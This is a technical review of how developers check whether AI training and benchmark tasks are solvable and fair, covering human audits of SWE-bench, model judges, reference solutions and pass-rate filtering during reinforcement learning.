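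OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. People had already rewritten its issues and added missing information, as Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) describe in *SWE-Bench Pro*. They also wrote a list of requirements for each task, based on the tests and the original fix, and where necessary named the functions and classes that the tests expected. Other reviewers checked the tests and dropped those that were irrelevant or too broad.

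GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks when given the requirements and names, and 8.4% when given only the problem description. Some of that gain may come from the extra guidance, but much of it probably comes from correct solutions that the tests would otherwise have rejected.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) audited the 731 public tasks. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then examined those 286.

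In one review, agents built on OpenAI's Codex investigated each task inside its repository several times independently. They could run the tests, read the surrounding code and study how models had failed. A researcher then read the summaries and made the final decision. The review classed 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken.

In the other, five trained software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the original fix before looking at the automated analysis. They gave each task a label and a severity rating, and passed disagreements on for further review. The engineers identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

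The engineers' and agents' labels for what was wrong mostly agreed, overlapping in 74% of cases. The engineers more often gave one task several labels. The largest difference was in tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

It is hard to say which count is more accurate. OpenAI regards the agent-assisted review as the more cautious one, which missed some problems that people saw. But agents can also search the surrounding code and find that a request that seems vague has only one sensible reading, so the engineers may have rejected some fair tasks. Both reviews combined human and automated work, since a researcher decided the agents' cases and the engineers eventually saw the automated analysis. Both also covered only the same 286 tasks, so neither could find faults in the other 445.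 OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

Human checking had therefore left serious faults in at least 16% of one benchmark and roughly 30% of the other. It had also removed a great many others, and unfiltered tasks would presumably have been worse. In both audits, people used models' attempts to decide where to look, which is a more modest role for human judgement than deciding alone which tasks are fair.

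### Whether the judge has to be a person

In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu's *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* directly tested the claim that only people can judge fairness. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, received a task's description and tests, but not the original fix or the repository. Each model was asked whether the tests would pass every correct solution that a competent developer might write without seeing the tests or the fix. A task was flagged only when both models answered no.

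The pair flagged 89% of the tasks that earlier human audits had identified as too strict, and 4% of the tasks that three human reviewers had approved and nearly all leading agents had solved. In 2025, Oliva and colleagues reported that their automated labeller was 67% accurate on the tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had found unsolvable. Models seem to have become much better at this since then, though the two tests are different.

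The two judges flagged 23% of all tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The first figure fits well with the 16% minimum from OpenAI's audit. The second is less certain because there was no set of SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be fair on which to measure false alarms.

Aggarwal and Hu also checked the flags by running code. They collected 2,186 solutions from leading agents that had failed only the new tests on flagged tasks. Claude then loosened the requirements that seemed unfair. A loosened test counted only if the unrepaired code still failed it and the original fix still passed. With these tests, 61% of the failed solutions passed. Looser tests will let some wrong solutions through, so they also had Claude loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed solutions to those tasks passed. The difference suggests that many of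 the rejected solutions on flagged tasks were correct, though a solution can pass a loosened test and still be wrong in ways the test no longer checks.

These results make it hard to argue that only a person can recognise an overly strict test. But people still supplied the standard, because the examples of unfair tasks came from human audits, and those from the original SWE-bench were ones all three reviewers had objected to. Nobody has measured how the two models do on borderline tasks, where human reviewers disagree and there is no agreed answer to score a model against.

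### People who attempt the tasks

Having reviewers attempt a task avoids some of the trouble with judging it, because nobody has to imagine what a person without the answer would do. *GameDevBench* (2026), a benchmark of game-development tasks, recommends that reviewers carry out a task as the best way to find its errors. A common error is a test that looks for an object under a name the instruction never gave. Reviewers may use any tool, including a coding agent, because the aim is to find faults, not to measure the reviewer. They should spend at most 15 minutes on a repair and mark the task as blocked if it needs longer.

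*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks from the research group XLANG Lab, has people complete its tasks as part of filtering them. One task requires the agent to file an expense claim using receipts, emails and bank records spread over several applications. Two annotators independently complete each task from start to finish and check that the instruction and environment are enough to solve it. Several leading agents then attempt it, which exposes further gaps in the scoring. The team revises tasks that cause disagreement and removes any that remain infeasible or ambiguous.

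The finished benchmark has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a person about 1.6 hours. The best agent at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of them. A filter that required one successful run from that agent would have kept about 22 tasks and discarded some 86 that people had completed. Allowing more attempts would have kept some of these, but the result shows how people can confirm that a task is solvable by completing it, even when a model can't. Most of the tasks were people's own work, though. The team also asked a language model for ideas, but its proposals often had unrealistic files or combined unrelated steps.

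People can also test program-generated tasks by attempting them, at least when the tasks are short. *RoboWits* (2026), a set of generated problems for a simulated robot, reports that three annotators steering the robot by remote control solved all 60 tasks in a random sample. Each try was limited to two minutes, but they could try as many times as they needed. This checked a sample and did not filter the full set, but it is better evidence that the generator's tasks are physically possible than an opinion based on reading them.

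### What a time limit does

Few developers can give people unlimited time to work on a task. With a time limit, the filter tests whether a person can solve the task in time, and the tasks it wrongly discards are mostly long ones. OSWorld 2.0 estimates that about 70% of its tasks take a skilled person more than an hour, so a one-hour limit would remove most of the benchmark.

In *REDSearcher*, annotators approved more than 85% of the search questions after reading them but solved only 47% within half an hour. If the approvals were correct and the two figures describe similar questions, a filter based on the timed attempts would discard at least 38 sound questions in every 100. The team used those attempts only to measure difficulty.

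Adding more people would help less than it might seem, because questions differ in difficulty. Three people working separately would solve 85% of the questions between them if each had the same 47% chance on every question. But if a question takes anyone two hours, none of the three will solve it in half an hour.

The effect was even stronger in *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a Korean benchmark. Native speakers had one 30-minute attempt at each of 60 search questions, with search engines but no language models. They solved 9, while GPT-5.5 solved 26. They ran out of time on 44 of the 51 they failed. The researchers had already checked the answers and sources for half of the questions by hand. Of those 30, the human participants solved 1 and GPT-5.5 solved 15. A filter based on the timed attempts would have discarded the other 29, including at least 14 that GPT-5.5 solved.

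*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), another search benchmark, uses the same 30-minute limit for the opposite purpose, discarding a question as too easy if any of three annotators solves it in that time. To establish that a question can be answered, judges follow the question writer's chain of evidence page by page and check that no other answer fits. Even experienced annotators only had to solve two of ten questions from an older benchmark to qualify as question writers, though they had to spend at least two hours on each question before giving up.

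## The case for proving solvability with a reference solution

Filters based on attempts keep only the tasks their solver can complete, whether the solver is a model or a person with half an hour. Some developers avoid that limit by requiring a worked solution for each task. If a script completes the task and the verifier accepts the result, the task is solvable, even if every current model fails it.

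The two approaches can give very different results. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) generated command-line tasks in 15 rounds of increasing difficulty and kept only tasks whose stored solution passed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 90% of a sample from the first round within four attempts, but only 2.5% of a sample from the last. A filter that required one success in those four attempts would have discarded almost all of the last round. The size of that loss depends on how many of the tasks were fair, and a passing solution is weaker evidence of fairness than it may seem.

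### The basic check

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FACET*, a pipeline for command-line tasks, write the check as a formula. Let e_0 be the state of the container when it starts, e_T its state after the reference solution has run, and V the verifier. The pipeline accepts a task if

(the container builds) ∧ ¬V(e_0) ∧ (the solution runs) ∧ V(e_T)

where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The verifier must reject the starting state and accept the state that the solution leaves behind. The solution always starts from a clean container, so leftovers from an earlier run can't help it.

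A task's test should fail on the starting state, because otherwise an agent can pass by doing nothing. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), which generates tool-use tasks, tests each target condition on the starting data and revises or replaces any that is already true. *Agent World Model in the Wild* describes a subtler case, in which the agent had to save something to an existing list and an old entry could satisfy the test. Its verifiers compare the final data with the starting data so that only new entries count.

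For tasks mined from code repositories, the programmers' original fix serves as the reference solution. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes tens of thousands of such environments, built from GitHub issues. In each, the fix had to make at least one failing test pass without breaking any passing test.

A verifier that rejects an untouched container may still accept poor work, so some pipelines also test verifiers on deliberately bad results. *CrossEnv* (2026), which generates tasks that span several applications, tests its verifiers on results with a missing operation or a wrong value. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) describes long command-line tasks made of segments, each with one key step. Each segment's verifier must fail both before the segment begins and after everything except the key step has been done.

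### Building the solution together with the task

A developer who writes the instruction first can't be sure that a solution exists, so several pipelines start from actions that are known to work. In *AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a language model explores an application, broadly at first and then in more depth. A model then reads the record of this exploration and writes a request that some of the recorded actions would fulfil. Those actions become the reference solution, and an agent replays them to confirm that they work. This method can produce tasks too hard for the agent to solve from the request alone, because the agent found the solution while exploring, before the request was written.

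DeepSeek expands its trip-planning tasks and their solutions together. A solution can only call the agent's tools and do calculations, so one that passes also shows that those tools are enough to solve the task.

Li and colleagues began with 639 tasks based on records of real terminal sessions. For each task, a model plans an extension, including what the tests will check and what the agent will be told. It then lengthens the solution script, adds any files or programs the script needs, updates the tests, and writes the instruction last. If the new solution passes in a fresh container and the task passes further consistency checks, the task can be extended again in the next round. Between the first and fifteenth rounds, the median solution grew from 67 to 374 lines, while the median instruction grew from 85 to 122 words. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), who used tasks from this collection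 to train a terminal agent in *T1*, attribute this difference to the order of construction, in which the extra difficulty goes into the work before the instruction is written.

Two experiments suggest that the order in which a model writes the parts of a task affects how often the task is valid. In a small pilot by Li and colleagues, 65.9% of candidates passed validation when the model wrote the solution first, compared with 41.8% when it wrote the instruction first. When accepted tasks fed into later rounds, the rates were 74.1% and 55.0%. In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, 46 of 99 tasks were valid at the first try when the model wrote the instruction, then the solution, then the verifier. That compares with 22 of 91 when it wrote the verifier before the solution, and 36 of 96 when it wrote all three parts at once.

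Both experiments measured how often the solution and the tests agree, but a model that has seen the solution may produce agreement by building the solution's accidental choices into the tests. For example, if the script saves a table as summary.csv, the model writes a test that looks for summary.csv, and the task passes. *CLI-Universe* guards against this by having separate agents write the tests and the solution without seeing each other's work. A pass is then better evidence, although both agents work from the same plan and could share its mistakes. *Veritas* (2026), a system that writes verifiers, withholds the reference answer and instructs the model to relax or remove any test that would reject a correct answer written differently.

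### Finding a solution with an exact solver

Some tasks are regular enough for a conventional program to solve. Rana and Ivanov generated 300 tasks in purchasing and manufacturing for Odoo, a widely used business system. An expert describes a type of work, and an engineer turns the description into a constraint program, which lists the decisions to make, the rules they must obey and the quantity to optimise. The pipeline fills in random orders, prices, stock levels and deadlines. A program called a constraint solver then searches systematically for the best plan. If it finds one, the pipeline derives the instruction, environment, reference solution and verifier from the same solved program.

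In one of the easier tasks, four customers want a total of 32 soundproofing panels within eight days. The warehouse has 27, so the agent must buy at least five. One supplier delivers in three days, but its price leaves a profit margin of about 14%, below the 28.7% that the instruction requires on new supply. Another delivers in six days at an acceptable price but has a minimum order of 11 panels. The remaining two deliver too late. In the stored plan, the agent buys 11 panels from the six-day supplier for the two most urgent orders. An agent that tries to buy exactly five would miss this solution.

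The pipeline rejected 732 parameter sets while producing 300 tasks. Quick preliminary checks removed 275 of these, and the solver stage removed the other 457. Solving took about 2.2 seconds per accepted task, including failed tries.

An exact solver can also prove that a task has no solution, which an agent's or reviewer's failure to solve it cannot do. In their main text, Rana and Ivanov attribute the solver stage's rejection of those 457 sets to time-outs, which would leave open whether the sets were solvable. Their appendix, however, lists 408 verdicts of "infeasible" and 59 of "unknown". These add up to 467, not 457, but the solver apparently proved that most of the rejected problems were impossible.

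The solver's proof covers only the constraint program, so the pipeline also runs the basic check in Odoo. The stored plan received full marks on all 300 tasks, and doing nothing scored zero on all of them. In 16,159 trials, no agent beat the solver's best result while obeying all the rules. Such a result would have exposed a flaw in the constraint program or the verifier.

Agents obeyed every rule of the tasks in only 25.9% of trials and reached the best possible result in 17.4%. Two models that used screenshots and mouse clicks never scored a point, and Rana and Ivanov stopped those runs after more than 500 trials. A filter that used either model with this interface would have discarded every task the model tried. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 38.3% of the tasks within five attempts using the same interface.

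A reference solution is the strongest kind of proof of solvability available, but it only works for tasks with explicit rules and results that are visible in the system's records. This excludes negotiation, persuasion and most matters of judgement. The instructions also have to be more explicit than many real requests at work.

### Giving the solver private help

Where no exact solver exists, a pipeline can help a model find a solution. *CLI-Universe* does this with its hint test, which keeps a task only if an agent with a private hint succeeds and another agent without it fails. The hint gives the key steps and the expected intermediate results. The successful attempt then serves as the reference solution for the basic check, which requires the tests to fail in the untouched container and pass after that attempt.

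The hint can save sound tasks that a filter with an unaided solver would discard. Suppose an agent solves a task in 2% of attempts without the hint and 60% with it. A filter that allows 16 unaided attempts has a 28% chance of keeping the task. The hint test has a 59% chance (0.98 × 0.60) and needs only two attempts.

Requiring the unaided agent to fail favours tasks with missing information. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate tasks omit a detail that the hint supplies. The unaided agent solves half of the 80 sound tasks and none of the other 20, while the hinted agent solves all 100. The test then keeps 40 sound tasks and all 20 broken ones, raising the broken share from 20% to 33%. A filter that required the unaided agent to succeed would have removed all 20 broken tasks.

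How often this happens in *CLI-Universe* depends on how well its earlier stages catch unclear instructions. Reviewing each task's plan raised the share of plans that human judges found acceptable from 72% to 91%, so some faulty plans remain. About a third of all candidates survive the full pipeline. Removing either the review of instructions or the review of tests lowered a trained model's score. *CLI-Universe* does not report the same comparison for the hint test, so that test's own contribution is unknown.

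### Why a passing solution does not make a task fair

The log-file task passes the basic check because its stored script saves the table as summary.csv, a name the script's author knew from the private sheet. An agent that reads only the instruction may choose another name and fail.

A passing reference solution proves that some sequence of actions leads from the starting state to one the verifier accepts. For the task to be fair, the agent must also be able to work out such a sequence from the instruction and what it can see in the container.

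A second version of the log-file task shows the difference. It has the same instruction and container, but its test looks for report.csv, and its stored script saves the table under that name. Both versions pass the basic check. An agent can't tell them apart, so however capable it is, it can't reliably pass both unless it saves the table under both names.

Li and colleagues call the first property "oracle validity" and the second "contract validity", and they require both. Contract validity means that every requirement in the tests appears in the instruction or can be inferred from the files. To show that their later tasks are better specified, they report that the tests cover 57% of the instruction's requirements in the median task of the last round, up from 42% in the first. But this measure only reveals requirements that no test checks. It would miss the fault in the log-file task, which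 tests for something the instruction never requires.

An audit of tasks from the same collection suggests that many tasks with a passing solution may still be unusable. Yang and colleagues had a language model judge 15,000 tasks that had passed an executable check. It accepted 5,902, called 3,251 borderline and rejected 5,847, or 39%. Reasons for rejection included hidden requirements, tests that leaked into the task, solutions that took shortcuts, and verifiers too weak to confirm the goal. The researchers do not report how many tasks had each fault, and a model's judgement can be wrong. They later repaired 6,875 tasks by changing only the instruction, which suggests that incomplete or unclear instructions were a common problem. Li and colleagues attribute the 2.5% pass rate in their last round to real difficulty, and the much longer solutions support this explanation, but the audit raises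 the possibility that hidden requirements account for part of it.

A stored solution can also bypass a broken part of the environment. Suppose a setup mistake leaves app.log out of the container for the log-file task. A script that counts errors in the log would crash and expose the fault. But if the author copied the correct counts from the private sheet into the script, it would write the table and pass without opening the log, even though an agent would have nothing to count. DeepSeek's ban on reading the database directly prevents one version of this shortcut. Zhai and colleagues' method prevents another, because an agent carried out each recorded action in the environment.

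The reference solution may be wrong. If it fails its own tests, as happened with some never-solved tasks in Terminal-Bench 3, running it exposes the problem. An error that the solution shares with the tests is harder to find. If both count a two-line error message as two errors, the solution passes and the verifier rejects every agent that counts correctly. Deriving the instruction, solution and verifier from one source, as Rana and Ivanov do, keeps them consistent but doesn't remove this risk. They acknowledge that a verifier can match its instruction and solution perfectly and still be based on a mistaken account of the business.

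Some of these gaps are easy to fix. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* requires every name that a test relies on, such as a path, port or account, to appear word for word in the instruction. A simple text search would catch the missing summary.csv, but not an unstated rule about how to sort the rows or round a number, because such a rule has no name to search for.

A more general remedy is to run the stored solution and then have agents attempt the task without it. *CrossEnv* keeps a task only if its reference solution works and at least two of five independent attempts succeed. The attempts test whether an agent can find a solution from the instruction and the tools, which the stored solution can't show. But they also make the filter depend on the solver's ability again. A sound task that the solver completes 10% of the time has only an 8% chance of passing. DeepSeek's rule of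 at least one success in 100 attempts would almost certainly keep that task, but it takes 20 times as many attempts.

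## The case for filtering by the learner's own pass rate

A strong model's success, a reviewer's approval and a passing reference solution are all evidence that somebody can complete a task. A developer training a model can ask more narrowly whether that learner, at its current stage, sometimes succeeds. If it always fails or always passes, every attempt earns the same reward and the learner gains nothing, whoever else could solve the task. On this view, the filter should keep tasks that the learner solves in some attempts and fails in others.

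Reflection, the company that makes the open-weight model Beam, takes this position in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report defines difficulty as difficulty "for training a particular model". A task is too hard if all or most attempts in a group earn nothing, and too easy if all or most earn full marks. Reflection collected several million tasks and kept nearly one million after filtering them for quality and difficulty.

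### How many attempts in a group are useful

Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, give a formula for how many attempts contribute to training. Suppose the learner makes N independent attempts at a task and passes each with probability p. All N pass with probability p^N, and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Otherwise the group is mixed, and every attempt in it affects the learner. The expected number of useful attempts is therefore

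N × [1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N]

If the learner solves a task 5% of the time, the chance that all eight attempts in a group fail is 0.95^8, or about 0.66, and the chance that all eight pass is negligible. The group therefore has mixed results about 34% of the time, so the expected number of useful attempts is 8 × 0.34, or about 2.7. At a 50% pass rate, the chance that all eight fail is only 1 in 256, as is the chance that all eight pass, so about 7.9 of the eight attempts are useful on average.

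| Chance of success per attempt | Useful attempts in a group of 8 | Useful attempts in a group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 61.6 |
| 0.50 | 7.9 | 64.0 |
| 0.95 | 2.7 | 61.6 |

Larger groups waste a smaller share of attempts on hard tasks, so Chen and colleagues recommend them for hard problems, along with removing problems that the learner cannot solve. They estimate that a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries may need 10,000 or more attempts to get a stable training signal, and few developers can run that many.

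The formula counts useful attempts but does not measure how much the learner gains from each. It gives the same value for a task solved 5% of the time and one solved 95% of the time, although the learner probably gains more from the first. Many developers choose pass rates that favor harder tasks.

### Measuring pass rates before training

One way to filter is to measure the learner's pass rates before training and keep only the tasks within a chosen range. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's rewards barely rose when it trained on a full set of mathematics problems. The developers then kept only the problems that the model had solved in one to four of eight attempts, and called this step highly important. Rewards on the two sets are hard to compare, though, because a set full of problems the model already solves leaves little room for improvement.

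In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence by comparing scores on separate benchmarks. They pooled about 78,000 mathematics problems and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, attempt each one eight times. The model got a mix of right and wrong answers on only 12.2% of the problems. Training on the whole pool raised its average score on eight benchmarks from 61.2% to 62.3%. Training only on the mixed-result problems where at least one correct answer finished within the length limit raised it to 67.0%.

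This comparison includes a model trained on unfiltered data, which Endless Terminals lacks. But the model had failed all eight attempts on only 6.3% of the problems and succeeded in all eight on about 81%, so most of the benefit probably came from removing easy problems. The gain also depended on the limit on answer length, which was about 16,000 tokens in both training and testing. When Lu and colleagues doubled the limit at test time, the model trained on the filtered set scored 72.0%, below the untrained model's 75.9%.

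*ProgAgent* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a window for agent tasks. Each task provides a database, a folder of files and a set of tools, and the agent writes short programs that call the tools. The pipeline builds every task at four sizes. The largest has eight times as many database rows as the smallest and up to four times as many files, but the instruction, tools and verifier stay the same. A stored solution must pass using only the agent's tools. A separate agent then writes its own solution at the largest size and repairs any mismatch it finds between the instruction and the verifier.

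After these checks, DeepSeek V4 Pro attempts each task eight times at each of four sizes. The pipeline keeps a task only if its pass rate at every size is above 0 and below 0.8, which means one to six passes out of eight. The filter kept 215 of 250 candidates, removing 14%. Chance alone could account for that loss, since a task with a true pass rate of 0.5 at every size would still fail the filter about 15% of the time.

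DeepSeek V4 Pro stood in for the learners, which were much weaker models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The substitution worked when the learners wrote programs to call the tools. They first imitated a stronger model's attempts, and the larger learner then began reinforcement learning with an average reward near 0.5. The substitution worked badly when the learners called tools one at a time, because they got no reward on the larger versions of each task and reinforcement learning had to use only the smallest. A pass-rate window measured on another model can therefore admit tasks that are useless to the learner.

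*FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring the learner itself and repeating the measurement as it improves. The learner is a coding agent with 4 billion parameters. Another model takes a real code repository and writes a problem statement, a fix and hidden tests. The latest version of the learner then attempts the task several times. If the task is too easy or too hard, the pipeline can revise and retest it.

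Each round of this process adds about 300 tasks. For the first four rounds, the target was a pass rate of 0.5. A first try at a fifth round produced smaller gains, so the team used a stronger model to write the tasks and accepted any pass rate above 0 and up to 0.5. After five rounds, the agent solved 61.5% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 37.2% before training.

### Dropping uniform groups during training

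A pass rate measured before training goes out of date as the learner improves. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, therefore filters during training, in a step called dynamic sampling. The trainer draws a set of problems, collects 16 answers to each, and drops every group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong. It keeps drawing problems until it has a full batch of mixed groups. For a group of size G, the rule is

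0 < number of correct answers < G

Dropping a group leaves its problem in the collection, so the trainer can draw it again later even if the learner got all 16 answers wrong.

The developers added five changes to their training method one at a time. The last, dynamic sampling, brought the largest gain, raising a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. Its effect could differ without the other four changes.

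The main drawback is the extra generation. If one problem in five gives a mixed group, the trainer has to run about five groups for every one it keeps. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar share when training models to use tools. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) gives this inefficiency as a reason to filter beforehand. Its filter used five attempts per problem by the model about to start reinforcement learning, and kept problems with a pass rate above 0 and up to 0.8. *DAPO* argues that the extra groups need not slow training much, because a few very long answers often determine how long each step takes. In its runs, the model reached the same score sooner with dynamic sampling.

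Several later methods try to limit the waste. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains an agent to query databases, draws 12 times as many problems as it needs and leaves places in the batch empty if too few groups are mixed. Liu and colleagues skip a problem before generating any answers if the model solved it every time in the last round or two. For most of training, a problem that the model solved every time in one round had a more than 80% chance of being solved every time in the next. *ThinkPrior* (2026) estimates how useful each problem will be before the learner has attempted any, then applies dynamic sampling to the most promising ones.

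Dynamic sampling can also lose hard problems by chance. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that when every problem gets the same number of attempts, the hardest ones rarely produce both correct and incorrect answers, so it gives harder problems more attempts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but gives extra weight to rare correct answers, so that hard problems have more influence when the model solves them.

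Not every experiment has found a benefit. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, after which the model did better without dynamic sampling. The paper suggests that the method may remove a problem's correct answers and leave only the bad ones. *DAPO*'s rule keeps or drops whole groups, so it cannot do that. The experiment may have used a different version of the method, or the decline may have had another cause.

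The two forms of filtering can also work together. *INTELLECT-2* filters its problems both before and during training, so the first filter removes most of the waste and the second adjusts to changes in the learner.

### How unstable the measurement is

A task's pass rate depends on the model, the tools and the limits on each attempt, as well as on the task itself. Lu and colleagues took 15,470 problems that GPT-5-nano had not solved every time and grouped them by whether they were solved in none, some or all of eight attempts. When they replaced GPT-5-nano with gpt-oss-120b and kept the same length limit, 32.3% of the problems changed groups.

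Some of those changes occur because the researchers left out every problem that GPT-5-nano always solved, so any problem that gpt-oss-120b always solved had to count as a change. In the full collection, where most problems are easy, the share of changes would probably be lower. Still, a developer who filters with one model and trains another would misjudge many of the harder problems.

The second experiment changed only the maximum length of an answer. gpt-oss-120b failed all eight attempts on 33.1% of the problems with a limit of 16,000 tokens, but on only 10.6% with a limit of 64,000. The higher limit therefore cut the share of apparently unsolvable problems by about two thirds without any training, because the model had more room to finish.

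An agent's pass rate also depends on the program that connects the model to its tools. In *ProgAgent*, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved more than 90% of the largest tasks at least once in eight attempts when it wrote programs to call the tools, but only 42% when it called them directly. A filter that used direct calls would have discarded more than half of these tasks, even though the model and instructions were the same.

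Kim and colleagues found that weaker models can be especially sensitive to the choice of agent program. Their learner solved 8.3% of SWE-bench Verified in an elaborate program, where about 96% of its attempts reached the turn limit. The same model solved 37.2% in a simpler program with five tools. A much larger model, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 66.5% in both.

Chance matters too, because eight attempts are a small sample. Lu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b eight new attempts at each of about 1,250 problems that it had previously failed eight times out of eight. It solved 9.5% of the problems at least once, although only the random sampling of its answers had changed.

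### Testing discarded tasks again

A filter based on the learner's pass rate sets priorities for one stage of training and does not measure the quality of the task itself. A task that the learner cannot solve now may be ideal later, so developers should keep the tasks they filter out and test them again whenever the learner, its tools or its limits change.

*Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, filtered its mathematics problems twice. The developers first filtered them with an early model, Mistral Large 2, and used the result to train a stronger one. The stronger model then graded the entire original collection, including the problems the first pass had removed. The developers considered the second pass crucial because the weaker model would probably have classed many difficult problems as unsolvable.

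*Kimi-Dev* (2025) returns to unsolved tasks throughout training. It began with 1,200 software problems that the model had solved at least once in 16 attempts. After every 100 training steps, it added 500 problems that the current model still failed in all 16 attempts. Such problems can still be useful, because a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail 16 attempts in a row 44% of the time. The model could therefore probably already solve some of the added problems occasionally, and it may have become able to solve others as training continued.

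Chen and colleagues re-evaluate their problems in every iteration. They class a problem as unsolvable if the model's accuracy is below 5%, solvable between 5% and 70%, and solved above that. Only solvable problems enter reinforcement learning. For each unsolvable problem, the model studies additional worked solutions and tries again, until it succeeds or uses up the budget for that problem.

Results on the 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed suggest roughly how many tasks a second test can recover. Two versions of the model, trained on new problems derived from those 1,250, solved 23.2% and 25.0% of the originals at least once. The untrained model had recovered 9.5% by chance, so training accounts for roughly 14 to 16 percentage points. Ordinary training would probably recover fewer, because its problems would not be derived from the ones being tested.

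### What the pass rate cannot tell a developer

A developer cannot tell from the learner's pass rate whether a task is broken or too hard, which matters when deciding whether to repair, retest or delete it.

In one of Kim and colleagues' tasks, the learner's pass rate changed with the problem statement, while the repository, the fix and the tests stayed the same. The task asked for a change to a Python library so that it would find the narrowest interval containing a given share of the data. The first problem statement did not specify whether the endpoints belonged to the interval or how to measure its width, and the learner never passed. When a second version included these details, the learner passed half the time. A third version named the faulty method and gave an input that made it crash, and the learner passed every time.

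A complete but very difficult task could also have had a pass rate of zero, like the first version. The pipeline kept this task because it could rewrite the statement.

The same ambiguity arises when benchmarks are filtered for difficult questions. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) generates questions that require both web searches and calculation, and discards those that the generating model solves too often. Human experts judged 76% of the remaining questions and answers valid. Outdated entries in the source database caused 35% of the errors. The model's failures therefore did not distinguish difficult but valid questions from faulty ones.

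Faulty tasks can also fall inside the window. If the learner guesses summary.csv in one of eight attempts at the log-file task, its pass rate is 12.5%, which is high enough for *INTELLECT-2*'s window. If the instruction instead gives the path but doesn't say whether warnings count as errors, a learner that chooses each reading half the time will have a pass rate of 50%, the rate the formula favours.

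Reflection deals with this by checking quality separately from difficulty. Its report lists reasons a sound task can look too hard, including missing context, formatting errors, websites the agent cannot reach, and overly strict memory or time limits. For software tasks, model judges examine groups of attempts that all failed and look for vague requirements, broken environments and grading failures.

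Such checks become more important each time a developer retests the discarded tasks. Suppose that 30 of 100 unsolved tasks are broken. If a better learner solves 40 of the sound ones, half of the remaining 60 will be broken, and half the attempts in the next round of testing will go to tasks that no learner can fairly solve.

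## What a solver's failures and successes reveal about a task

A solvability filter can discard a sound task because the solver failed it (a false discard) or keep a broken task because the solver passed it (a false pass). How often each error happens depends on the solver, the number of attempts and, above all, the mix of tasks the pipeline produces.

### How often bad luck discards a sound task

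A filter that requires one success discards a sound task only if all k attempts fail. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is 1 minus pass@k:

chance of a false discard = (1 − p)^k

The table shows how this chance falls as the filter allows more attempts.

| Solver's chance per attempt | Lost after 2 attempts | Lost after 16 | Lost after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
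| 0.50 | 25% | under 0.01% | practically never |
| 0.20 | 64% | 2.8% | practically never |
| 0.05 | 90% | 44% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 98% | 85% | 37% |

Some pipelines stop at two attempts. After GPT-5.4 had flagged the TMax tasks that had visible faults, Yao and colleagues had the same model attempt each remaining task twice, and dropped the tasks it failed both times. This removed roughly a third of the tasks that had passed the fault check. Yao and colleagues describe the dropped tasks as too difficult or incompatible with their infrastructure, but some were probably dropped by chance, since a model that solves a task half the time has a one in four chance of failing it twice.

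A developer sees only the failures and has to estimate the solver's true pass rate from them. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), which measures how often agents damage the systems they work on, gives 95% confidence intervals for events that never occurred. The true rate could be as high as 37% after none in eight runs, and 21% after none in 16. By the same arithmetic, a solver that has failed a task 16 times in a row might still pass it one time in five. After 100 failures in a row, the upper limit falls to about 3.6%.

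### A pool of 1,000 tasks

The formula describes a single sound task, but a developer has a pool of sound and unsound tasks and wants to know what the filter discards. The table shows how a filter with 16 attempts per task would sort a hypothetical pool of 1,000 tasks.

| Type of task | Number | Chance per attempt | Discarded | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, ordinary | 500 | 0.5 | 0 | 500 |
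| Sound, hard | 100 | 0.05 | 44 | 56 |
| Sound, beyond the solver | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Broken, impossible to pass | 270 | 0 | 270 | 0 |
| Broken, passable by a shortcut | 30 | 0.3 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 414 | 586 |

Here the filter reduces the share of broken tasks from 30% of the pool to 5% of the tasks that remain. But only 65% of the 414 tasks it discarded were broken, and the other 144 were sound.

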